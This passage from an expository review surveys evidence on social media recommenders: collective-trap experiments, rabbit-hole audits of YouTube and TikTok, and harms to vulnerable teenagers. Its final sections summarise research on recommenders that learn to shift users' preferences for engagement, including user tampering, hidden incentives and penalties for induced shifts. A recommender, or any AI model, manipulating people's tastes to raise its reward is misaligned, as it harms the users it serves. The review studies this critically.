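The experiments also don't separate the benefit of being without the app from the drawback of being left out, because each participant quit while nearly everyone they knew stayed.

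### Paying for everyone to leave

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tried to separate the two. In the summer of 2023 they asked American college students to put a price on going four weeks without TikTok or Instagram under several conditions. Their main results cover 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

They first asked each student how much she would need to be paid to leave by herself. A computer would then draw an offer at random, and she would be eligible to take part if the offer was at least the amount she had named. Naming more than she needed couldn't raise the offer but could make her miss out on one she would have accepted, so she did best by answering honestly.

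The students then considered a mass deactivation at their own university, which the researchers said they would carry out if two-thirds of its students signed up. In one version, each student named her price for leaving when all the other participants had been offered money to leave too. In another, she chose whether everyone, including herself, would leave. The researchers would pay each of the others exactly what that person needed to leave, so her choice wouldn't make them worse off.

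| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | users want $55 | users want $47 |
| Leaving when the others have also had an offer | users want $39 | users want $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | users would pay $24 | users would pay $6 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The dollar figures are averages. They show how a person can value an app and still wish that it didn't exist. The price she wants for leaving alone measures the gap between two situations:

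price for leaving alone = value of being on the app with everyone else − value of being the only one off it.

Both values on the right are relative to a world in which nobody has the app. The average TikTok user would pay $24 to live in that world, so being on TikTok with everyone else is worth −$24 to her. She would want $55 to leave while everyone else stays, so being the only one off it must be worth −$79. She uses TikTok because losing $24 is better than losing $79. The same calculation for Instagram gives −$6 for being on it with everyone else and −$53 for being the only one off it.

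Students who didn't use the apps would pay an average of $65 to have others leave TikTok and $39 to have them leave Instagram, so they too seem to dislike being off the apps while others are on them. A Brookings brief (2026) reports that including these students raises the average for TikTok from $24 to $43.

This is a problem for the usual argument from revealed preference. The student chooses TikTok freely, knows what she is getting, and may have perfect self-control. Her choice shows that using TikTok is better for her than being left out, but she would be better off still if it didn't exist. Deleting her account wouldn't give her that, because the other students would still be using it.

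*How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) argues that platforms don't need to addict people to keep them. Students' explanations support this more strongly for Instagram than for TikTok. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked students who would prefer a world without the app why they still used it, 76% of those on Instagram mentioned the fear of missing out and 11% mentioned addiction. For TikTok, the figures were 40% and 33%.

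Another group of students went through the same procedure for navigation apps such as Google Maps. On average, they wanted to be paid to accept everyone losing access, so the earlier results don't just reflect a general dislike of technology.

It's less clear how far the results apply to other people. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and nearly three-quarters of the users in the final samples were women. Those who refused may have liked the apps more. The researchers asked both groups of Instagram users whether they would prefer a world without it, which allows a rough correction. Among those willing to take part, 57% said yes, compared with 39% of those unwilling. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, which is still a large share of users.

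The mass deactivation never happened, because no university came close to the two-thirds needed. Students in the Instagram study put the chance of recruiting enough people at 45% on average, so most of them probably took the choice seriously, but they never experienced the result. Some might have missed the app by the second week, even with everyone else gone.

The trap is also fairly weak evidence about recommendations. It could arise with a chronological feed, since people stay because everyone else is there. It becomes relevant to design if operators gain by making it worse to be off the platform. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that they do, and suggest that posts that disappear after a limited time may increase the fear of missing out. They didn't test whether any ranking system has learned to do the same.

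### Are stated wishes the truer ones?

Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say they want. Answers commit people to nothing, often fail to predict what they do, and may be what they think the researcher wants to hear. Someone who enjoys quarrels may say she wants fewer of them because that sounds better. If so, the answers in the Twitter audit partly reflect what users thought sounded good rather than what they wanted.

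Part of the audit is evidence against the idea that people answered to look good. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt people's feeds from their answers, the feeds contained less hostility towards the reader's own political side but about as much as before towards the other side. A person trying to look good would presumably have rejected both. The new feeds also contained fewer posts from the other side, so what people want on reflection may still be partisan, and giving them what they say they want could leave them hearing less from their opponents.

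The student experiment asked the same people hypothetical questions and gave them choices with money attached. If people exaggerated their discontent when no money was at stake, more of them should have rejected the apps in their hypothetical answers. That happened with Instagram, where 57% of users preferred a world without it and 46% were willing to pay for everyone to leave. But with TikTok, 33% preferred a world without it and 60% were willing to pay for everyone to leave. This is only a rough test, because the hypothetical question concerned the whole world and the other a month on campus, but it gives no sign that hypothetical answers consistently overstate people's dissatisfaction.

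The limits in *Digital Addiction* are harder to dismiss as talk, because setting a limit is an action. If someone sets a half-hour limit in the morning and gets round it at midnight, she has made two choices, and an economist who trusts only behaviour has to decide which one reveals her preference. Most researchers in this area favour the earlier choice. The model of two selves assumes this, and there are reasonable grounds for it, since people are usually better informed and less tired when they plan. But people who are planning can also make mistakes, such as underestimating how much they will need something silly at the end of a bad day. A participant working through twenty posts for a survey may similarly undervalue what she would want on the bus home.

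So neither survey answers nor choices should automatically take priority. A survey answer carries more weight when the person also gives something up to act on it, and a choice carries more weight when she could easily have chosen otherwise. By that standard, the evidence on hours is the strongest, because people gave up something they could have had. The amount of money a student would want for quitting TikTok by herself is weak evidence that TikTok benefits her, even though the money is real.

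### What each figure is a share of

It would be convenient to have one number for how often recommenders work against people, but these studies count different things.

| What researchers counted | Result | Share of what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted posts | 13% | Top posts in a ranked Twitter feed, 2023 | 13% in chronological order |
| Unwanted political posts | 22% | Political posts in the same feed | 16% in chronological order |
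| Use due to self-control problems | 31% | Time on social media | A model of the same people without temptation |
| Users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% for TikTok, 46% for Instagram | Student users who agreed to take part | Four weeks with the app switched off on campus |

The table leaves out the regret reports because they have no total to divide by. The figures in it can't meaningfully be multiplied together, and the largest doesn't measure how bad the feeds are. A student could be among the 60% and still enjoy every video TikTok shows her.

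Only the figures for posts compare different ways of ordering a feed, which isolates the effect of ranking. They suggest that in early 2023 Twitter's ranking produced no extra unwanted posts overall, but about six extra unwanted posts per hundred political posts. The larger figures for hours and whole services combine any effect of ranking with the effects of friends, habit and the phone itself.

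## Does the system lead users to harmful content, or do users lead the system?

The Twitter audit compared two orderings of a person's feed at one moment, so it couldn't show how the system's recommendations and the person's viewing influence each other over weeks. Critics fear that this feedback produces a *rabbit hole*, a run of recommendations that grows narrower or more harmful as the system responds to the user's behaviour. Defenders answer that people who watch extremist or self-harm videos mostly went looking for them.

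### How a mild taste can fill a feed

Suppose 2% of the videos on a service are sad ones, and a new user's feed starts with the same 2%. She finishes 60% of the sad videos she sees and 40% of the others. Each day, the system sets the share of sad videos in her feed equal to their share of the videos she finished the day before. In terms of odds (the number of sad videos divided by the number of others), this gives

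tomorrow's odds = today's odds × 60/40.

The odds that a video in her feed is sad grow by half every day. After ten days, 54% of her feed is sad videos, and the share keeps rising towards 100% even though her taste hasn't changed. If she had finished sad videos slightly less often than others, the share would have shrunk.

If the system fills only half the feed this way and draws the other half from the whole catalogue, the share of sad videos for the same user settles at about 3.8%.

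The user and the system together cause the drift here. The feed wouldn't drift without her taste, but her taste would have only a mild effect if the system didn't copy it so closely. Real recommenders predict a response to each video and mix in new topics, so they could resemble either version. Researchers therefore have to compare what a person sees with what she would have seen if her feed had been chosen differently.

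### Why a viewing history can't settle it

A viewing history doesn't show what someone would have watched without recommendations. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) illustrates the problem with someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. Estimates based on counting such clicks attribute 10–30% of a site's activity to recommenders. But the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway, so the true effect is probably smaller.

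The history can also understate the system's influence. If a user searches for a conspiracy channel by name, the log records the visit as her own choice, even if she first found the channel through a recommendation a year earlier.

One way round this is to use automated accounts. Researchers decide how each account behaves and record what the service shows it, so they know that differences between feeds don't come from real people's tastes. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, for example, used 360 accounts, with 60 imitating each of six political groups. Such tests are good for finding out what a system can show, but much worse for measuring how often people see it, because the accounts may not behave like real users. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube's recommendations, found that most studies ignored personalisation. Many just followed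 chains of suggestions from a starting video.

Researchers can instead ask volunteers to donate their data, or to install a browser extension that records what they watch and what the service offers them. This captures real behaviour, but it doesn't show what the same volunteers would have watched without the recommender. A third method, *counterfactual bots*, combines the two. Several automated accounts copy a real person's viewing history, then some stop copying and follow only the recommendations.

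### YouTube after 2019

YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and claimed that people then watched much less of what it calls borderline content. Two detailed studies of real people's histories cover only the period after that change, so they can't test the earlier claims that YouTube was radicalising people.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020, for a median of 133 days each. They used experts' lists of extremist channels, such as white supremacist ones, and of "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. The "alternative" category is broad, and Joe Rogan's channel accounted for over a fifth of the time people spent on its channels.

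They then counted rabbit-hole events under increasingly strict conditions. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It took them to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
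| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

About one visit in 10,000 met the full definition, and 3% of people had at least one such visit. For moves that ended at an extremist channel, the figures were about one visit in 50,000 and 1% of people.

0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels, and 1.7% accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels. The heaviest viewers tended to have expressed hostility to women in a 2018 survey. About half of all views of these channels came from links outside YouTube.

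These results favour the defenders, though less than they first appear to. The strict definition leaves out subscribers, so someone who discovered a channel through YouTube in 2018 and subscribed would count as seeking it out. The 2018 survey doesn't rule this out, because the older recommender was already running when people answered it. For reasons like these, Chen and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound.

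Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, began with histories from a panel of nearly 88,000 American desktop users. Far-right viewing dominated only about 1% of the histories they sampled, so they deliberately over-represented it. Of the 125 people they chose to copy, 93 were consumers of far-right videos and 32 watched almost entirely centrist ones. The experiment had four steps:

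1. Four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos as the real person, in the same order.
2. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos.
3. The others each watched 60 videos that YouTube recommended. One took the top suggestion beside each video, another picked at random from that sidebar, and another picked at random from the home page.
4. The researchers scored the political slant of every video by its channel and calculated, for each person,

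preference = slant of the person's own path − slant of the recommended path.

A positive number means the person went further than the recommendations would have taken them. The number was positive for all three ways of following recommendations. It was largest for the heaviest consumers of far-right videos and small for centrists.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also had accounts with a far-right viewing history switch to videos that a centrist had watched. Far-right suggestions nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, however long the earlier history was. The home page adjusted more slowly and still showed a few far-right suggestions after 90 videos.

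This is the best evidence that YouTube's recommender wasn't pulling people towards extremes in 2023, but the experiment makes an unusual comparison, between a real person who chooses among suggestions and an account that accepts them blindly. The real person could have reached many of the videos she watched through the sidebar, so her path wasn't free of recommendations.

Chen and colleagues found that when people were watching an extremist video, about 54% of the recommendations beside it were for extremist or alternative channels. An account that picked at random would leave such channels after about two clicks on average, but a person who wanted more would find around ten suitable videos in a list of twenty. The same sidebar could therefore make the average path more moderate and still make it easy for a committed viewer to stay. On this evidence, YouTube rarely led people to extremist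 channels, but it kept recommending such videos to people already watching them.

### What TikTok does with a few seconds of attention

The YouTube results may not apply to TikTok, where the next video starts automatically and the user chooses only how long to watch, so the system learns mostly from watch time. It also learns quickly. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) tested this with accounts that showed an interest in gaming or food, and *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) reports that amplification of such interests often occurs within 200 recommendations. A typical user, who watches about 90 videos a day, could reach that number in just over two days.

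For *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi ran 30 new TikTok accounts for a week in January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases expressing distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half for help, such as "mental health advice". Each account watched 14 of the resulting videos for 10 to 15 seconds each, then scrolled through 40 videos a day in one of three ways.

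| Behaviour after the search | Share of mental-health videos in the feed | Videos a day |
|---|---|---|
| Watched mental-health videos for an extra 25 seconds | about 45% | 18 |
| Watched everything for 6–8 seconds | 16–20% | 6–8 |
| Skipped mental-health videos after about 7 seconds and lingered on others | 11–13% | 4–5 |

What an account searched for made little difference to how many mental-health videos it got, but it did affect the mix. Among accounts that lingered, those that had searched for help got more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress got more potentially harmful videos than supportive ones. Potentially harmful videos, including some about suicide and self-harm, appeared in every condition.

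Jamie and colleagues conclude that a single search has a lasting effect on recommendations even when the user avoids the topic. Their design can't quite show this, because every account searched. Without accounts that never searched, we can't tell how much of the 11–13% is just the usual amount of mental-health content on TikTok. The language model that labelled the videos was also imprecise, scoring 65% out of a possible 100% for potentially harmful ones on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. But the difference between 45% and 12% is too large for labelling errors to explain easily.

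For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a researcher ran three accounts registered as 13-year-olds in France in July and August 2025, rewatching videos about sadness or mental health and skipping everything else. Sad videos appeared in all three feeds within five minutes, before the researcher had shown any preference. Within 20 minutes, the feeds were almost entirely mental-health videos, and within 45 minutes, expressions of suicidal thoughts had appeared in two of them.

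Amnesty International then had 12 automated accounts replay parts of one of these histories. When sad videos made up 4.9% of the history, they made up almost 13% of what TikTok recommended next. When they made up 7.6% of the history, they made up 16% of recommendations. TikTok responded less strongly to self-harm videos, but it still recommended more of them as accounts watched more.

The 4.9% includes only videos that the account had watched for more than 1.75 times their length, and the account skipped most other subjects. Sad videos therefore took up far more than 4.9% of its viewing time. The test shows how TikTok responds to a child who watches almost nothing else for long, as some children in distress may well do. It doesn't show what happens to a child who watches an occasional sad video among many others.

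*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) seems to contradict these findings. Saffari and Pierri ran accounts in France, Italy and Sweden with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40. In April 2026, the accounts scrolled the feed, searched for terms such as "drugs", "casino" and "blood", then scrolled again. Between 35% and 56% of the search results were harmful by the researchers' definition, but the share of harmful content in the feed afterwards was roughly the same as before the searches. They conclude that search was the main route to harmful content, rather than amplification by the recommender.

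The two results are consistent because the accounts scrolled differently. Saffari and Pierri's accounts moved on from each video after half a second to one second, so they gave TikTok almost no watch time to learn from, while the accounts in the other two audits watched videos. Searching for harmful content doesn't seem to change the feed much by itself, but lingering on it does.

Saffari and Pierri also found a lot of harmful content in the feeds of accounts that only scrolled. The rate was about 23% in France at every age and reached 49% for 19-year-olds in Italy. However, the largest category was sexually suggestive videos, which many adults wouldn't consider harmful. The language model's labels also agreed only modestly with those of human annotators, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the rates are even roughly right, most of this exposure comes from what TikTok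 shows people by default, rather than from the user or the feedback loop.

Registering with a child's age may protect users less than parents hope. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* cites an audit of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram in which accounts registered to 13-year-olds were shown harmful content sooner and more often than accounts registered to older users. Saffari and Pierri found no such general pattern, though 13-year-olds who searched got nearly as much adults-only material as adults did.

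All of these audits may date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier results reproduced poorly and stayed valid only for a short time. (Regulators have nevertheless acted on the same concern, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*.)

### Teenagers who already feel bad about their bodies

During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then examined what they had seen over three months. Reuters obtained the results, which appear in Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*. For the 223 who often felt bad, 10.5% of what they saw was close to eating-disorder content, such as posts that judged body types or prominently displayed particular body parts. The figure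 for the others was 3.3%.

If the vulnerable fifth of teenagers and the rest looked at the same number of posts, this material made up 4.7% of the average teenager's feed, and the vulnerable fifth received 43% of all such posts shown. The average would give a poor idea of what either group saw.

Meta's researchers wrote that they couldn't tell whether the posts made teenagers feel worse or teenagers who already felt bad sought them out. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who reviewed the study for Reuters, thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. She pointed out that much of what people see comes from the feed, not from search. Meta's existing screening tools also missed 98.5% of the sensitive content in the study, so the company could hardly have kept it away from the teenagers most at risk. A Meta spokesman said that since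 July 2025 the company had halved the amount of age-restricted content it shows teenagers, so the 10.5% figure may be out of date.

Donated TikTok data help explain how users could lead a system to content they don't want. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) reviews an analysis, led by Griffiths, of over a million videos from users' feeds. People with eating disorders were only slightly more likely than others to "like" dieting videos, but TikTok showed them far more of these videos. This is probably because they watched them for longer without endorsing them. People with eating disorders also found it much harder to stop using TikTok than healthy users did, although both groups used it for about the same amount of time.

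In the model of two selves, we'd expect this if the impulsive self controls watch time and the deliberate self presses "like". The user leads the system, but not by any choice she would defend on reflection. *'Falling down the rabbit hole'* (Parnell, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) collects accounts of feeds like this from interviews with 17 young people who had experienced disordered eating. According to Griffiths and colleagues, one of its themes was "View One, See More". The interviews can't show how common the experience is, because the researchers chose people with a history of disordered eating.

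The evidence for short-term harm is stronger than the evidence for long-term harm. Griffiths and colleagues report experiments in which young women felt worse about their bodies after watching pro-anorexia or dieting videos. It is still unclear whether months of TikTok use make an eating disorder worse. One study followed 229 Belgian girls for about nine months and found no link between their TikTok use and later changes in body image, but it was too small to rule one out.

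### Experiments that change the feed

Researchers can determine which way the influence runs by randomly assigning people to different feeds. The largest experiments of this kind took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election and studied politics rather than mental health.

One experiment gave some users a roughly chronological feed, which cut their time on the apps. Guess and colleagues (2023) measured its effect on *affective polarisation*, which is how much people dislike those on the other political side. Milli and colleagues report that the study found no significant change over periods of up to three months. In another experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Facebook showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. These people also saw less uncivil content and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly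 spread misinformation, but their polarisation didn't change noticeably.

Other researchers later objected that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the chronological experiment did not use the usual ranked feed. If they are right, the comparison made the ranked feed look better than it normally is, which would affect both the earlier finding that chronological feeds contained more untrustworthy material and the result on polarisation.

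A more basic limit of these experiments is that changing one person's feed doesn't change what other people post. The Polish party that made its posts more negative because of Facebook's formula would have reached users in both groups of such an experiment. A harm that works by changing what people write can therefore be large without appearing as a difference between the groups.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* tested whether slanted YouTube-style recommendations change people's political attitudes. Participants watched or skipped a political video and then chose the next from four suggestions, for up to five videos. For some, three of the four suggestions agreed with the video they had just seen, and for others only two did. The slanted suggestions had little effect on people's attitudes. This is reassuring about short-term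 exposure, but it doesn't rule out the effects over months that critics of rabbit holes worry about.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used language models to identify posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. For ten days, they reordered the feeds of 1,256 people so that some saw more of these posts and others saw fewer. This changed how participants felt about the other party, and seeing more of these posts also made people sadder and angrier straight away.

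The results from X and Facebook don't necessarily conflict. Switching to chronological order changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out, while moving only hostile posts isolates the effect of one change. Piccardi and colleagues show that an operator could make its users' feeds less upsetting by reordering posts, but X has since published a new ranking design, so the effect may be different now.

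### How an average can hide the people a feed harms

Suppose a feed lowers the well-being of one user in a hundred by half a standard deviation, which would move a typical person from the middle of the population to about the 31st percentile. Suppose it makes everyone else very slightly happier, by 0.01 standard deviations. The average effect is

0.01 × (−0.5) + 0.99 × 0.01 = +0.0049.

By this measure, the feed does a tiny amount of good. An experiment with 10,000 people in each group would have a margin of error of about 0.028, so it would find no significant effect. Yet on a service with 100 million users, the feed would seriously harm a million people.

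Each group in the experiment would contain about 100 of the vulnerable users. If the researchers had identified them beforehand, for instance with a questionnaire about eating disorders, they could have compared only those people and estimated the effect to within about 0.28, which is precise enough to detect a loss of 0.5. So a large experiment on a general population may be less useful here than a small one on vulnerable users.

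None of the experiments that changed people's feeds dealt with self-harm or eating disorders. Researchers can't ethically show more self-harm videos to people at risk, but they could reasonably show them fewer.

### How often, and to whom

The best available rate for YouTube users in general is from 2020. Over about four months, 3% of people followed at least one recommendation to a more extreme type of channel that they hadn't subscribed to, and such visits made up 0.01% of the total. This is a minimum, because it excludes anyone the older system had already led to such channels. It also counts moves towards extreme channels whether or not people regretted them, so it isn't quite a rate of adversarial interactions.

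The range is much wider for teenagers who often feel bad about their bodies, who made up about a fifth of those Meta surveyed. Instagram's ranking could have added anywhere from zero to about seven posts close to eating-disorder content to every hundred they saw. The figure is zero if they sought out all the extra posts themselves, and about seven if the ranking caused the whole difference between them and their peers. The TikTok findings make zero unlikely for a feed that learns from watch time, since accounts that lingered on mental-health videos were shown about four times as many of these videos as accounts that skipped them. But those accounts were automated, and nobody has measured how many real users in distress watch in the same way.

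## Do recommenders learn to change what users want?

The user whose feed filled up with sad videos still had the same taste as before. Some critics make the more serious claim that a recommender can learn to change users' tastes, because some tastes lead to more clicks than others.

The best-known argument that they do comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell argues that a system that maximises clicks does better to change a user's preferences so that she becomes more predictable than to look for items she already likes, since it can then show her items she is likely to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. In a forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) called this a bold and surprising claim and asked what supports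 it.

### Why a predictable user is worth more

Suppose two people each see an equal mix of left-wing and right-wing political posts, and each clicks on half of them. The first person clicks on 50% of the posts from either side, while the second clicks on 90% of the left-wing posts and 10% of the right-wing ones. They are equally interested in politics, but a recommender that knows their preferences can get 90 clicks per hundred posts from the second person by showing only left-wing posts, and only 50 from the first. If it could make the first person more like the second, it would gain up to 40 clicks per hundred posts.

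Whether a recommender has an incentive to change what users want depends on how far into the future its objective extends. Researchers model the user as a *state*, meaning everything about her at a given moment that affects how she will respond. A recommendation may get a click, and it may also change her state, and so how she responds to later recommendations. A *myopic* system maximises the next click and ignores the change of state, while a system that maximises clicks over a long run takes it into account. Engineers usually build the second kind with *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time.

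For example, suppose an open-minded user clicks on 50% of mixed news and 30% of partisan commentary. Each piece of commentary she sees has a 20% chance of making her a partisan, who clicks on 80% of such commentary from then on. The myopic system shows her mixed news. For the other system, a piece of commentary is worth showing if

clicks lost now < chance of changing her × extra clicks per later recommendation × number of later recommendations.

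Recommending partisan commentary once loses 0.2 clicks at first, then gains 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06, clicks on each later recommendation. So changing her increases total clicks if at least four more recommendations will follow. Over 30 recommendations, mixed news would bring 15 clicks and partisan commentary about 21.5.

Russell's claim therefore needs a qualification. He describes typical systems as maximising the probability that a user clicks on what she is shown, but a system that maximises only that has no incentive to change her unless later clicks count too. A myopic system can still change people by accident. If this user had clicked on 55% of partisan commentary from the start, the myopic system would have shown it to her, and she would still have become a partisan.

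### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines *user tampering* as manipulating a user's opinions as part of a strategy to maximise long-term engagement. The paper uses a causal diagram with one arrow from the recommendation to the user's interests and another from her interests to her later clicks. A system rewarded for later clicks may therefore have an incentive to influence her interests, even though it never observes them directly.

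An incentive doesn't guarantee that the system will learn to act on it, so Kasirzadeh and Evans add a stricter test. A recommender exploits user tampering if it sometimes recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. The long-run system in the example above meets this test because it would have shown mixed news in such a world, while the myopic system that changes people by accident does not meet it.

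In the simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There are five kinds of user. The "strong left" user, for instance, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post, a 10% chance for a centrist post and a 10% chance for a right-wing post. The simulation assumes that seeing posts from the opposing side makes left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to 75%.

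Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half showed them the left-wing posts they had become keener on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists mostly got what they already liked, because the simulation gave the recommender no way to polarise them.

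Some rough arithmetic shows why this increases clicks. If the strong left user saw only left-wing posts, she would click on about 12 of the 30. I assume, for illustration, that ten right-wing posts would be enough to take her to the maximum. Those ten would bring 1 click, and the next 20 left-wing posts would bring 15, for a total of 16.

A much simpler recommender, which chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever had done best, did about as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the learning system repeatedly settled on polarising people when it could have earned a similar reward without doing so. But the result also suggests the incentive to polarise was weak in this simulation, so a small penalty might have removed it.

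The result depends on the assumption that opposing posts reliably polarise people. Kasirzadeh and Evans base this assumption on studies of social media users but say that their version is greatly simplified. When Facebook showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, their polarisation hardly changed, so real users may be harder to polarise or depolarise than simulated ones. The simulation shows that a learning system can discover and exploit the polarising effect of opposing posts if it exists.

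### Why a short-sighted objective may not be enough

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how an obvious-seeming remedy, making the recommender myopic, can fail. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A recommender can cause one by changing what its users are interested in, or by driving some users away and keeping others. In the paper, an incentive to cause such a shift is called "hidden" if the system does not act on it.

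One test of this used a simple game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the learner's score by half a point now but raises it by a point on the next turn.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

A myopic learner should always defect, and the simplest learners did. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate because this selection favoured those that did well over time, even though each learner's objective still covered only the current turn.

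Another type of myopic learner cooperated in three of five runs without any such selection. It usually repeated its previous move, so it wrongly credited cooperating now with the benefit of having cooperated before.

An operator that compares versions of a myopic ranker for several weeks, then keeps the one people use most, is also selecting for long-run success. The operator might end up with a ranker that changes its users even if nobody designed it to, though Krueger and colleagues didn't test this.

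One study simulated a news recommender that learned to predict clicks. It assumed that showing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic, and that people come back more often when the top article interests them. Users' interests and the mix of users were therefore certain to shift, and the experiment tested whether the training method affected how fast and how much. Over 20 runs, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained.

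At a given accuracy above 60%, population-based training caused more shift, and below 60% it caused less. If real systems behaved the same way, the problem would grow as prediction improved.

Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each learner between separate copies of the environment, so that it wouldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This nearly eliminated cooperation in most versions of the game but didn't work well in the news simulation.

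### Estimating a shift and penalising it

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that operators estimate how a recommender would change people before releasing it. Their method uses records of what users were offered and what they chose:

1. A model learns to infer each user's current preferences from her history, by finding preferences that predict her next choice.
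2. The model simulates what she would choose from a list produced by the new recommender.
3. It adds that choice to her history, infers her preferences again and repeats the process.

The method has to assume how preferences lead to choices. It also needs a standard for judging the changes it predicts. Carroll and colleagues use two. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is her "natural" preferences, which they define as those she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They then score a recommender by adding three quantities:

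score = engagement under her current preferences + value of the same items under her initial preferences + value of the same items under her natural preferences.

A recommender trained on this score loses points if it gets engagement by giving people tastes they wouldn't otherwise have had.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. The users started near 130°, but their choices were less random near 80° and especially near 270°, so a system could get more engagement from them if their preferences moved there. The simulation also assumed that at each step, users shift towards preferences that the recommendations they expect would satisfy better, but resist large changes.

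| How the items shown were valued | Myopic | Long-run | Long-run with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By users' current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By their natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement and pushed users into one small region of the circle. The content they consumed there had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. The myopic recommender caused a weaker shift of the same kind. The penalty kept users much closer to where they would have been without the recommender's influence, but it reduced the long-run recommender's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though an operator might disagree.

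These figures come from a test that used full knowledge of how the simulated users changed. When Carroll and colleagues used their learned model instead, the unpenalised long-run system scored 8.91 rather than 6.33. That was still well below the penalised system's score, but it overrated the system that the method was meant to flag. They also say they chose a set-up in which a long-run system would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and that this may not hold in real settings.

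Even a system with such an incentive may be limited in how it can change people's preferences. *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) studies users whose choices depend on what they have chosen before. Such a user might strongly dislike the most profitable items whatever her history. A narrow taste can also cost the operator money, for instance if advertisers later pay less for that kind of content and the user is hard to interest in anything else. In this model, requiring varied recommendations can make it easier for the operator to learn what works, so a long-run objective doesn't always favour narrowing people's interests.

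### When the changed person approves

Suppose the user who rated the guitar lesson 8 and the arguments 2 has spent six months with a feed full of arguments. She now rates the arguments 7 and the lesson 4. The feed is serving her well if we judge it by her new ratings, but not if we judge it by her original ones.

The definition of an adversarial interaction appeals to her considered judgement, but that judgement has changed. Asking her the next morning won't help, because she will sincerely say that she enjoyed the arguments. This is also a difficulty for those who blame measurement, since a system trained on survey answers could gain by changing what people answer. (Language models trained on users' approval raise the same problem.)

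According to *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?*, a forum essay, Russell asks whether it could ever make sense for someone who prefers A to B to choose to prefer B instead. Sometimes it could, as when a smoker wishes she didn't want cigarettes, or someone takes a course in classical music because she hopes to enjoy what now bores her. But these people want the change beforehand and know how it will happen. A user whose feed gradually makes her enjoy quarrels may have neither wanted that change nor known how it would happen.

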